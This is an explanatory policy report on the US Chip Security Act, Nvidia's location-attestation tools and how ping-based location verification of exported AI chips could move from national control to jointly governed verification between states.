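# From National Chip Security Mandates to Jointly Governed Verification of AI Chips

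## What is a chip security mandate, and what would make verification jointly governed?

A chip security mandate is a national law or rule requiring certain artificial intelligence (AI) chips to carry, or be subject to, a chip security mechanism, which is a means of checking that nobody has diverted them to a forbidden buyer or country. The mechanism can be software, firmware (the low-level code that starts and runs a device), a hardware feature, an inspection, or a signed statement from a company. The leading example of a mandate is the Chip Security Act, a bill in the United States Congress. It would require chipmakers to track where their most advanced AI processors are and to alert the government when they suspect diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Congress was still considering chip bills of this kind on 3 December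 2026, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

A single state's legislature or ministry writes a chip security mandate, and that state's officials read the results. Jointly governed verification means checking compliance with an agreed rule when no single state controls the rule, the design, the keys, the data or the response. For AI chips, it exists so far only in proposals. The usual comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks that states do not use civilian nuclear technology for military purposes. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's tools one by one as possible patterns for AI.

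### AI chips, export control and diversion

An AI data-centre chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that performs vast numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. These operations make up most of the computation in training and running a large AI model. Companies install these chips by the thousand. Based on the figures used in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a site drawing 10 megawatts holds roughly 10,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

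States that want to influence AI tend to start with chips because the other ingredients, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and send. Chips are also countable, hard to hide in large numbers, and made by very few companies, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a UN Scientific Advisory Board brief that gives the independent scientists' view and not the UN's. The Board says that one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that, further up the supply chain, three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the chips' finest features.

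Because there are so few suppliers, some governments have leverage, and the United States has used it most forcefully. An export control is a law that requires sellers to get the government's permission, usually a licence, before sending listed goods to certain places or users, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the American controls on AI chips. By mid-2025 these controls covered more than a dozen countries. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that they affected harmless uses as well as the military uses Washington was targeting.

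Diversion occurs when a lawfully exported chip ends up in a place, or with a user, that the licence does not allow. The way chips reach their buyers makes this easy. Nvidia sells some directly, but others pass through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, then a handful of large distributors, then a scattered network of small resellers, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. American law makes foreign resellers liable too. But enforcing even a purely national control can depend on other states, because American officials may need the local government's cooperation to trace chips through a reseller's records or inspect its premises.

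Paperwork and stickers are also easy to fake. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which American prosecutors accuse three men affiliated with Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators replaced machines that had already gone to China with dummy servers bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Cases like this explain the interest in evidence from inside the chip.

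### How a distant server can recognise a chip

That evidence relies on digital signatures. A signer has two linked numbers, a signing key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a message *m*, the signer's device combines it with the signing key to produce a string of digits, *s*. Anyone else can then use the public key to check whether *s* matches *m*. The check fails if even one character of *m* has been changed, and nobody who has only the public key can feasibly produce an *s* that passes.

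A chip keeps its secret key in the root of trust, a small protected part that all the chip's other security claims depend on. In remote attestation, a device signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs, and a distant party can check that statement.

Suppose a chip is in a data centre in Lisbon and an inspector's server is in Frankfurt. At the factory, the maker placed a secret key in the chip's root of trust. The maker then used its own key to sign a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to chip number 4711. The server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before. The root of trust signs that number together with a digital fingerprint of the chip's firmware, and the chip returns the result with its certificate. The server checks the maker's signature on the certificate, the chip's signature on the reply, and the fingerprint against a list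 of approved firmware. Because the number is new, a recording of an old reply will fail. If all the checks pass, the inspector can conclude that whatever holds the key of chip 4711 answered just now and reported approved firmware.

The inspector still does not know where the chip is, so location verification also times the chip's replies to several landmark servers, which are trusted servers at known places. Both claims fail if someone extracts the secret key, because an impostor elsewhere can then answer as if it were the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), consider protecting this key the main security problem of location attestation. MIRI's *Summary* of their report states that chipmakers did not design the security of today's chips to keep a well-resourced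 attacker from getting the key.

The example involves two secret keys, and the maker's matters more for relations between states. The key inside chip 4711 authenticates only that chip, while the maker's signing key certifies all of the maker's chips, so whoever controls it could certify a chip that does not exist. If the maker also holds the key that approves firmware, it could approve a version that produces false reports. A foreign government that relies on such an attestation therefore relies on the company that holds those keys, and on any government that can give that company orders.

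### Five questions of control

Whether verification is national or joint depends on who writes the rule and chooses which chips it covers, who designs and checks the mechanism, who holds the keys and runs the servers, who sees the results, and who decides how to respond.

One example is an arrangement that Nvidia announced at the end of November 2026. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, the company said that "neoclouds" (firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence tool, which confirms each Nvidia chip's identity and location, so that BIS can carry out audits. This is a company's condition of business and not yet a law, but American organizations fill almost every role. An American firm picks the customers and supplies the tool, and an American agency audits. Press accounts differ on whether the cloud provider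 or Nvidia carries out the check. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for providers that fail to comply. The tool covers a little over 100,000 chips so far, roughly half a percent of Epoch AI's world total, though the two counts may not cover quite the same products.

| Question | National mandate | Jointly governed verification |
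|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule and says which chips it covers? | One state, which can change it alone | The member states, whose consent any change needs |
| Who designs and checks the mechanism? | A chipmaker, to the satisfaction of its own government | Designers whose work experts from every member state can inspect |
| Who holds the keys and runs the servers? | A company or agency under one state's law | Several holders, none of whom can act alone |
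| Who sees the results? | The company and its national enforcement agency | All members on equal terms, or a body that answers to them |
| Who decides the response? | One state, through licences, fines and prosecutions | The members, by a procedure they agreed beforehand |

Countries can agree on a joint rule for verification while its operation remains national. For example, ten allies might agree on one rule while a single American company continues to hold every key.

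Recent American decisions on chip sales to China show what sole control of the rule means, since no other state had a vote in them. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. By the end of November members of both parties in Congress were trying to write a permanent ban on sales of the most advanced chips to China into the annual defence bill.

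The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that rivals would need multilateral auditing of hardware and software before they could be confident that the design contained no secret "backdoors". Baker and colleagues worry about mechanisms that can enforce a rule as well as check it, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. Access to the results is also sensitive for the state being checked, since the location and number of its chips may reveal something about its military or intelligence work. Scher and Thiergart see it as an advantage that attestation may reveal only a chip's general location.

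*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from arms control between unilateral and cooperative verification techniques. Unilateral techniques, such as satellite photography, work without the watched state's help. In cooperative techniques, a "Prover" tries to demonstrate compliance and a "Verifier" examines the evidence. Attestation is cooperative because somebody must leave the chip switched on and connected. A chip security mandate puts this cooperative technique under unilateral control. The exporter can do this by making cooperation a condition of the sale, but its leverage weakens once the buyer has other suppliers.

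### What an international agreement would have to check

Export control mainly concerns where a chip is and who has it. An agreement between states about AI itself would also have to cover how chips are used, because a chip can accurately report that it is at its licensed address and still be used to train a model that the agreement forbids.

Scher and Thiergart consider three goals for such an agreement: locating the chips, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and ensuring that when one state tests another's AI model, it is testing the real one. For the second goal, they describe "compute accounting". If a site runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, it has 7.2 million chip-hours to explain. If inspectors can confirm work that used 7 million of them, for example by re-running a sample of the logged jobs on computers that both sides trust, 200,000 remain. If the smallest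 forbidden run needs a million chip-hours, this site cannot have done it alone. Five such sites working together could have, which is why Scher and Thiergart treat training spread over many data centres as a serious difficulty.

Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, divide the task differently. A verifier must establish that the declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. They propose six layers of evidence. One is security features on the chip, which a location mandate would partly supply. The others are devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure such things as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

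No feature in new chips can solve the problem of the hidden chips. Epoch AI's researchers traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owning company, but the facilities they could identify held only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden facilities will break down before the other parts of a regime. Monitoring known sites and tracking new chips hold up better in their analysis, which leaves aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. Some rules would need almost complete coverage. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers scanning users' prompts and AI systems' answers for forbidden research. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, this method gives high confidence only if inspectors monitor virtually all the relevant clusters.

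Experts disagree about how soon any of this could work. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited success with AI-enabled weapons. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gathered expert estimates for hardware-based checks, which ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Secrecy is part of the problem. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks that the confidential-computing features of current chips, which let a program run on data that its operator cannot read, are probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on them against a determined effort by the United States or China.

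Location checks could be ready sooner. Avellar and Grunewald include timing-based checks among the methods that could be in place in about a year, and they see export control as a chance to test tools that a later AI agreement could use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly suggests that informal checks between states could evolve into a formal agreement. That paper is about flexHEG, a proposed tamper-proof enclosure and processor for checking how an AI chip is used. Both arguments leave open who would control the tools by the time of such an agreement.

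Proposals for moving from national mandates to joint control follow four routes. Allied states that produce chips or chipmaking equipment could adopt requirements similar enough that one mechanism satisfies them all. Chip makers in different countries, including rival countries, could build to an open specification that any of their governments can inspect. An exporting state could sell a rival state chips it would otherwise withhold, if the rival accepts verification features in them. Or several states could share control of the signing keys, so that new firmware or an official finding is valid only when enough of them sign it.

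## What do the current American mandates require?

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with seven colleagues from both parties. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

The latest official text of the bill is the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Huizenga drafted it on 28 June 2026 to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that authorizes American military spending. The House apparently never voted on it, and lawmakers circulated newer wording in November, so the final terms may differ. Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have a year to require some means, of its own choosing, of showing that exported AI chips have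 not gone to forbidden countries.

### The timetable and the central duty

When the bill becomes law, the Secretary of Commerce must begin assessing possible mechanisms, consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, industry, outside experts and the public. The Secretary must send Congress a report within 210 days of enactment, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the report would be due on 29 July 2027, the proposed regulations on 27 September and the final rule on 31 December. The Secretary would then have about three months after proposing the regulations to consider public comments and finish the rule.

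By the same one-year deadline, a chip security mechanism must secure every covered product that is exported, re-exported from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must reliably show whether the product has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern". These destinations are the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, and any others the Secretary adds.

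A mechanism can do what the June text requires by showing only that a chip is outside the embargoed countries, without showing where it is. If a chip licensed for a data centre in Malaysia were moved to Thailand, such a mechanism would not detect the move.

The duty also applies only "to the extent consistent with" the recommendations in the Secretary's own report, so a Secretary who recommended nothing stronger than periodic audits could meet it with periodic audits.

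The covered products are AI chips designed or marketed for data centres, and computers that contain them. The text defines these products by their export-control categories, chiefly 3A090 and 4A090, and adds "functionally equivalent" items. It excludes ordinary central processors, network switches and chips not meant for data centres. The requirements apply to companies that design chips, such as Nvidia. The text does not direct the Secretary to apply the requirements to companies that only manufacture chips, such as TSMC.

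The duty applies only when a chip is exported or transferred, so it would miss many of the chips already sold and in use. A chip that reached Malaysia before the rule took effect and never changed hands again would need no mechanism. The Secretary could still check its owner and location under a separate power that covers products already exported.

Stronger requirements could follow. Within two years of enactment, and then once a year for three years, the Secretary must assess possible enhancements. The assessment must cover ways to prevent tampering, their effect on the chip's performance, any new security weaknesses they might introduce, and what it would cost an attacker to defeat them on a large scale. The Secretary may require an enhancement within two years of completing the assessment. If the bill is signed at the end of 2026, the first assessment would be due at the end of 2028,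 and a requirement based on it might not arrive until the end of 2030.

### What counts as a mechanism

The June text lists several acceptable mechanisms, and any one of them could be enough if the Commerce Department agrees.

One is a periodic audit or inventory at the buyer's approved site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the word "periodic", because an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment first. She says she has no legal experience. She was reading the version that a House committee approved in March, but the June text keeps the same wording. Her concern is practical, given the dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro indictment. The text would allow the Commerce Department to require surprise visits but does not oblige it to.

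Another is a periodic attestation by a company that all its chips are accounted for. The company makes this statement itself, so the chips need not perform remote attestation. This option suits an American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad. The company must show that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) accepted such statements only from companies with headquarters in the United States and their subsidiaries. The June text also accepts them from any other entity that the Secretary considers reliable, which could include a foreign company. But the condition about continuous control still mentions only American companies, so it is unclear what a foreign one would have to prove.

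The text also allows "ping-based" location verification through a landmark server, using secure software or firmware. It does not specify who would run the server. The Secretary may accept any other mechanism or combination of mechanisms that can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

If the Commerce Department accepted audits and company statements as sufficient, American chips could comply without any new technical feature, and there would be no keys or landmark servers for other states to share.

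### What the text does not order

Near its end, the June text has a list of limits that begins "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to". Under the limits that concern the chip itself, the Secretary need not require a mechanism that could hinder the chip's functions, such as a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, or geofencing, which stops it working outside a set area. The Secretary also need not require location verification that depends on physical changes to hardware, or anything that would meaningfully weaken the chip's cybersecurity.

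Supporters can fairly say that the bill requires none of these things, but it does not ban them either. Another item in the same list preserves the Secretary's other powers under export law. A future Secretary who wanted geofencing would need authority from outside the Chip Security Act, but the Act would not prevent its use.

Under the same list, the requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States. An Nvidia chip in a Frankfurt data centre could fall under the mandate, while an identical chip in Virginia would not.

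### The clauses that affect other countries

The June text lets the Secretary vary the required mechanisms by region and by company, based on national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion. A buyer in one country might have to accept timed location checks, while a buyer in another only has to file an annual inventory. Foreign governments have no say in which requirements apply to their companies.

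The Secretary may also keep a record of every covered product, including its location and current user, and may require information for it from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the product. If the Commerce Department used this power in full, it would have a register of the AI chips that American companies had sold abroad. No clause in the text gives other governments access to the register.

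One clause does take account of foreign law. Some countries require certain data to stay within their borders (data localization), and others restrict the sharing of personal data. The proposed regulations must explain how the mandate would work in such countries and offer flexibility where their laws call for it. This could change how a French or Indian data centre reports its chips, but the Secretary would still decide how much flexibility to give.

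Chips that carry mechanisms could also face looser export controls. The 210-day report must include any recommendations for relaxing those controls so that companies could send the chips to more countries. Later reports must do the same for enhanced mechanisms. The Secretary need not recommend any relaxation, and the June text does not itself relax any control.

The waiver clause ties the American mandate to foreign competition. Each year the Secretary must compare foreign AI chips with American ones. To waive a requirement, the Secretary must find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security. The Secretary must also find that the government's other export-control powers have not dealt with foreign chips that escape the requirements and are on sale in sufficient volume. Congress must receive 30 days' notice and a detailed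 quantitative analysis.

If a foreign company began selling large numbers of comparable chips without a mechanism, and buyers who disliked American checks switched to them, the Commerce Department could suspend the mandate only after showing that its other powers had failed. The mandate's survival therefore depends partly on what other chip-producing countries require, which gives the US government a practical reason to want them to adopt similar rules.

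The June text does not provide for sharing data, keys or rule-making with another government, and it does not mention signing keys. The officials the Secretary must consult are all American, and the outside parties are companies, experts and research organizations. Foreign companies in the supply chain could presumably take part, and the State Department could pass on an ally's concerns, but neither gives another government any control.

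### How the bill changed

Successive drafts gave the Commerce Department more time and more freedom. An unofficial copy of the original bill on congress.wiki has the shortest deadline and the most specific demand. Huizenga's amendment of August 2025, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), doubled the time allowed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*.

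| Version | Deadline | What a covered export must have |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 180 days | Mechanisms that carry out location verification |
| August 2025 | One year | A mechanism that permits location verification |
| March 2026 | One year | A mechanism that shows whether the chip has gone to a destination of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| June 2026 | One year | The same, to the extent consistent with the Secretary's own recommendations |

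The March wording in the table comes from Rehman, who quotes the committee's text. Between March and June, the standard changed from what is practicable, which an outsider could dispute, to what the Secretary has recommended.

The duty to report suspected diversion weakened too. The August 2025 version of the bill obliged the Secretary to make licence-holders notify the government. Under the June 2026 version, the final rule "may" include a reporting requirement, so the Commerce Department could choose whether to adopt a duty that press accounts treat as a central part of the bill. If it did, companies would have to report, even without proof of diversion, whenever a mechanism still failed to confirm that a chip was in order after a reasonable time for repairs. A disconnected chip could trigger a report, as could evidence that someone had tried to falsify its location.

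### The dispute over the bill

Supporters of the mandates start from China's shortage of computing power. FDD Action quotes Chris McGuire, a former American AI policy official, as saying that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap will grow to seventeen times by 2027. It adds that Chinese technology founders have named access to computing power as their main constraint, ahead of money and engineers. If this is right, a smuggled chip is worth far more to a Chinese developer than a domestic one, and detecting diversion protects a significant American advantage. The seventeenfold figure is a forecast from an advocate of controls, but the argument would hold with a much smaller gap.

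FDD Action also said in March that the bill would require location verification on advanced chips before export. That description fit the original bill better than the version the committee approved a day later, which also accepted audits.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had reached China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. His concession helps the supporters' case that diversion happens, but it does not show how much of it a location check would catch.

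The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, has called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Rehman assumes that pressure from the association lengthened the deadlines, but offers no direct evidence. The objection applied more strongly to the 2025 bill, which required location verification within 180 days. The June text requires only techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment, does not require hardware changes, and allows an audit instead. Nvidia's recent decision to require some overseas cloud providers to use its location-checking software also suggests that such checks can work when the customer cooperates. Smugglers will not cooperate, so the harder technical question is whether a mechanism can withstand someone who controls the chip.

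Critics of the wider package of chip bills warn that shutting Nvidia out of China would give Huawei a protected home market to grow in. The Business Times considers this the strongest argument against the restrictions, but it applies mainly to sales bans, and the Chip Security Act does not ban any sales. This bill's competitive risk is that buyers elsewhere might choose chips without American checks, a situation the waiver addresses.

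The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the March version would require only $12 million in federal spending from 2026 to 2031. That would not pay for many foreign inspections, so companies would probably do most of the checking themselves.

### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

Huizenga's June amendment appears to have failed before reaching the House floor. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may offer to a defence bill before the House debates it. For the 2027 bill, it limited them to a printed list. It allowed more than 300 and blocked hundreds of others, according to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists only one floor amendment from Huizenga, on the transfer of missile technology to Australia and the United Kingdom, and none on chip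 security. The House passed the bill on 22 July, according to Picon's (2026) *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language*.

The Chip Security Act could also enter the defence bill through the Senate. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a 15 July news report on the senator's website, said the Act would be part of the manager's amendment, a package of changes prepared by the senators in charge of the bill. The report relied on unnamed sources and noted that Democrats had voted the day before against starting debate on the bill because of the Iran war and the bill's cost. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with a version that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed.

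The scandal around Nvidia in November gave the bill new momentum. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers' rental of chips abroad, and a week later, on 23 November, it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers then circulated revised wording for several chip bills, including the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill.

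By early December Congress had only weeks left to decide. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that chip bills had stalled for more than a year before the scandal. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that at least a couple of the measures had as much as a 65% chance of passing. This was an advocate's estimate for the group of bills, and the chance for the Chip Security Act alone could be lower. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending.

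Republican leaders also had a reason to settle the terms quickly, because Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January 2027. Bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends, so the Chip Security Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it if the defence bill leaves it out and Congress does not pass it separately.

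## How does location verification work, and who runs each part of it?

Ping-based location verification uses how quickly a chip replies to a ping to work out the farthest away it could be. It is one of the mechanisms that the Chip Security Act would accept. Most later work builds on *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank.

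### From a reply time to a distance

A location check uses the same signed exchange as the earlier Lisbon example, but the landmark server also times it. The server starts timing when it sends the random number, stops when the chip's signed reply arrives, and converts the elapsed time into a distance. Most AI chips cannot manage an internet connection themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same machine relays the messages. A later implementation plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, warns that this processor must not be able to produce signatures itself, because the check could then pass while the AI chip was somewhere else.

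Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal had at most *t*/2 milliseconds to travel each way, so the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

*d* = 200 × *t*/2 = 100*t*.

A 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables do not run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign its response.

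IAPS illustrates the calculation with real network measurements. A message takes 4.665 milliseconds to travel one way between data centres in Tokyo and Osaka, so a server in Osaka can place a Tokyo chip within 933 km, which excludes China. A message from Shanghai to Osaka takes 24.24 milliseconds, which raises the limit to 4,848 km. If a Japanese company secretly resold its chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the measurement would establish only that the chip could not be confirmed to be in Japan, not that it was in China, and the regulator would have to investigate.

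Adding servers narrows the area. Suppose two servers are 1,500 km apart and each receives a reply in 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,000 km of both, in an area about 500 km across and 1,300 km long. A third server could shrink this area further, but a single server close to the chip helps most, since a reply in 1 millisecond means the chip is within 100 km of that server.

A chip's operator can delay a reply but cannot send a correct one before the random number arrives. If the operator adds 10 milliseconds to a 10-millisecond round trip, the limit on the chip's distance grows from 1,000 km to 2,000 km, and the larger circle still contains the chip. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is near, but a slow reply does not show that it is far away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence".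 IAPS suggests setting a maximum reply time and treating any slower chip as possibly being in a forbidden place.

### Accuracy and cost

Accuracy depends mostly on the distance to the nearest server. Alpay and Alpay tested this on rented Nvidia chips, using RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices. For a B200 chip, they received replies from 169 devices and discarded one because its registered position made its result physically impossible. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named. The nearest device recorded a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which meant the chip was at most 79 km from that device. The measurements also ruled out all 11 false locations Alpay and Alpay tried.

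Location estimates were less precise where measuring devices were sparse. One test placed an older V100 chip within 270 km of its declared site. In another, with only 30 measuring points, the tightest distance limit was 3,168 km, and the timings alone could not rule out that a machine supposedly in Sofia was in Reykjavik.

These tests timed the host machine's network connection, not a signed reply from the chip, and the providers showed no sign of trying to cheat. They show how accurate internet timing can be when the operator cooperates. Academic tests on other computers give similar figures. The implementation plan cites errors of under 100 km with 80 servers in Europe and with 450 in the United States. The American test used the method in *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), which still works when some servers report false times.

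An error of 100 km is usually small enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not near a border, where *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends additional checks. Scher and Thiergart also describe the method as relatively imprecise. They consider it highly feasible but estimate that it would take two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald estimate about one year.

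Published cost estimates differ, though all are small compared with what chipmakers earn. In 2024, IAPS estimated that several dozen servers would be enough to keep chips out of forbidden countries, and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Avellar and Grunewald, citing Brass and Aarne, give just under $1 million for the firmware alone and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. At IAPS's running costs, $2.5 million a year would pay for roughly 400 to 1,250 servers, so Avellar and Grunewald's higher estimate would fit a much denser network.

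### What Nvidia has built

Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Avellar and Grunewald call that prototype rudimentary. In December 2025 an Nvidia official described the company's own version, which would estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with servers run by Nvidia. The official claimed no more than the accuracy of other internet-based location services, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

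Nvidia presented the software that month as an optional service that customers would install themselves to monitor the health of their chips. It said the software could read data but could not change how a chip worked, and that Nvidia chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The software became Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia now intends to make compulsory for some foreign cloud providers.

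According to Nvidia's description, the released product checks a chip's identity and configuration daily or on demand. A small program on the host machine collects measurements from the chip, which signs them with a key certified under Nvidia's root of trust. The program sends the signed measurements to an Nvidia service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia produces when it builds the firmware and returns a pass or a fail.

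In the description, the tool groups machines by the location under which the customer enrolled them, with no mention of timing replies. Enrolled location is weaker evidence than reply timing. The November announcement said that the tool verifies location, but it is unclear whether the tool uses timing to do so. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

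Fleet Intelligence can attest only Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For now, it cannot attest the H200, an older Hopper chip that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia was looking for ways to extend the location feature to older chips, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

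### Where the method is weak

Timing works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that it cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage, when much smuggling takes place. A chip that stops replying may have been stolen, but it may also have failed or be behind a badly configured firewall.

Ordinary network traffic can also produce misleading results. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. For 356 milliseconds, the formula gives a maximum distance of 35,600 km, which rules out nowhere on Earth. The implementation plan therefore calls for comparing measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip.

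To get tighter limits, that plan replaces the theoretical speed of signals in fibre with speeds measured between the landmark servers. For each delay, it uses a distance that covers about 95% of the measured distances. The result is a statistical estimate rather than a physical limit, so an operator with an unusually fast private connection could make a chip seem nearer than it is. Using the speed of light in a vacuum would prevent this, but IAPS found in its trials that chips in their declared locations might then fail more than half the time.

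The servers need protection too. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the servers shifted the apparent location by about 700 km. An impostor could also answer with a copied key, so *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognising chips by their physical fingerprints instead.

How secure location verification must be depends on who is trying to cheat. IAPS expects even an imperfect system to deter companies that fear being caught and to raise costs for others. For treaty verification, where a state might spend heavily and not mind being caught, it says the hardware or software would have to be provably secure. No published prototype meets that standard, so a system good enough to catch smugglers may still be too weak for an agreement between rival states.

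### Who runs each part

IAPS left open whether chipmakers or a government agency should verify locations. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chipmakers do most of the work by writing the firmware and running the landmark servers. Exporters or buyers would start a check whenever BIS, the American export-control agency, asked for one. The Chip Security Act does not assign these roles, but Nvidia's current practice is close to their proposal.

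| Part | Who would probably run it under an American mandate | What a second state would need in order to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip key | The chipmaker installs it, and the buyer holds the chip | Independent tests of the chip's protection, and evidence that the maker kept no copy |
| Certificate | The chipmaker signs it | A complete list of certificates, and a way to match each one to a real chip |
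| Firmware | The chipmaker writes, approves and updates it | Access to the code, proof that the chip runs that code, and a say over updates |
| Landmark servers | The chipmaker | Servers of its own, or servers that both states can inspect |
| Database | The chipmaker or BIS | Access to the relevant entries and to a record of every change |
| Alarm | The chipmaker flags a chip, and BIS investigates | An agreed threshold, the original timings and a procedure for disputes |

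Supporters of the bill stress that companies, not the government, would prove where chips are (for example, the Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*). This may reassure American buyers who worry about surveillance, but it does less to reassure foreign governments, because the companies are subject to American orders. China's main cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies.

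Nvidia has published the source code of the Fleet Intelligence program that runs on the host machine. A foreign expert can therefore see what data the program collects and sends. But Nvidia also controls the chip's firmware, the certificates, the reference values and the service that compares them, so the program could work exactly as published and still deliver a false result.

Landmark servers are the easiest part to duplicate because they are ordinary computers that cost a few thousand dollars each. The database is harder to share because it may reveal who owns large numbers of chips. Certificates and firmware are harder still. A second state would depend on the chipmaker's signing keys no matter how many servers it ran, unless several states shared control of those keys or it had another way to recognise a chip.

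Tee and Happel tested one way to identify a chip from small manufacturing differences. These differences affect the order in which parts of the chip finish when they race to update a shared counter, and this order can serve as a fingerprint. In 480 tests on 24 H200 chips, they identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single new reading, and every time when they used the better match of two readings. A state that had recorded the fingerprints itself would not need the maker's certificate.

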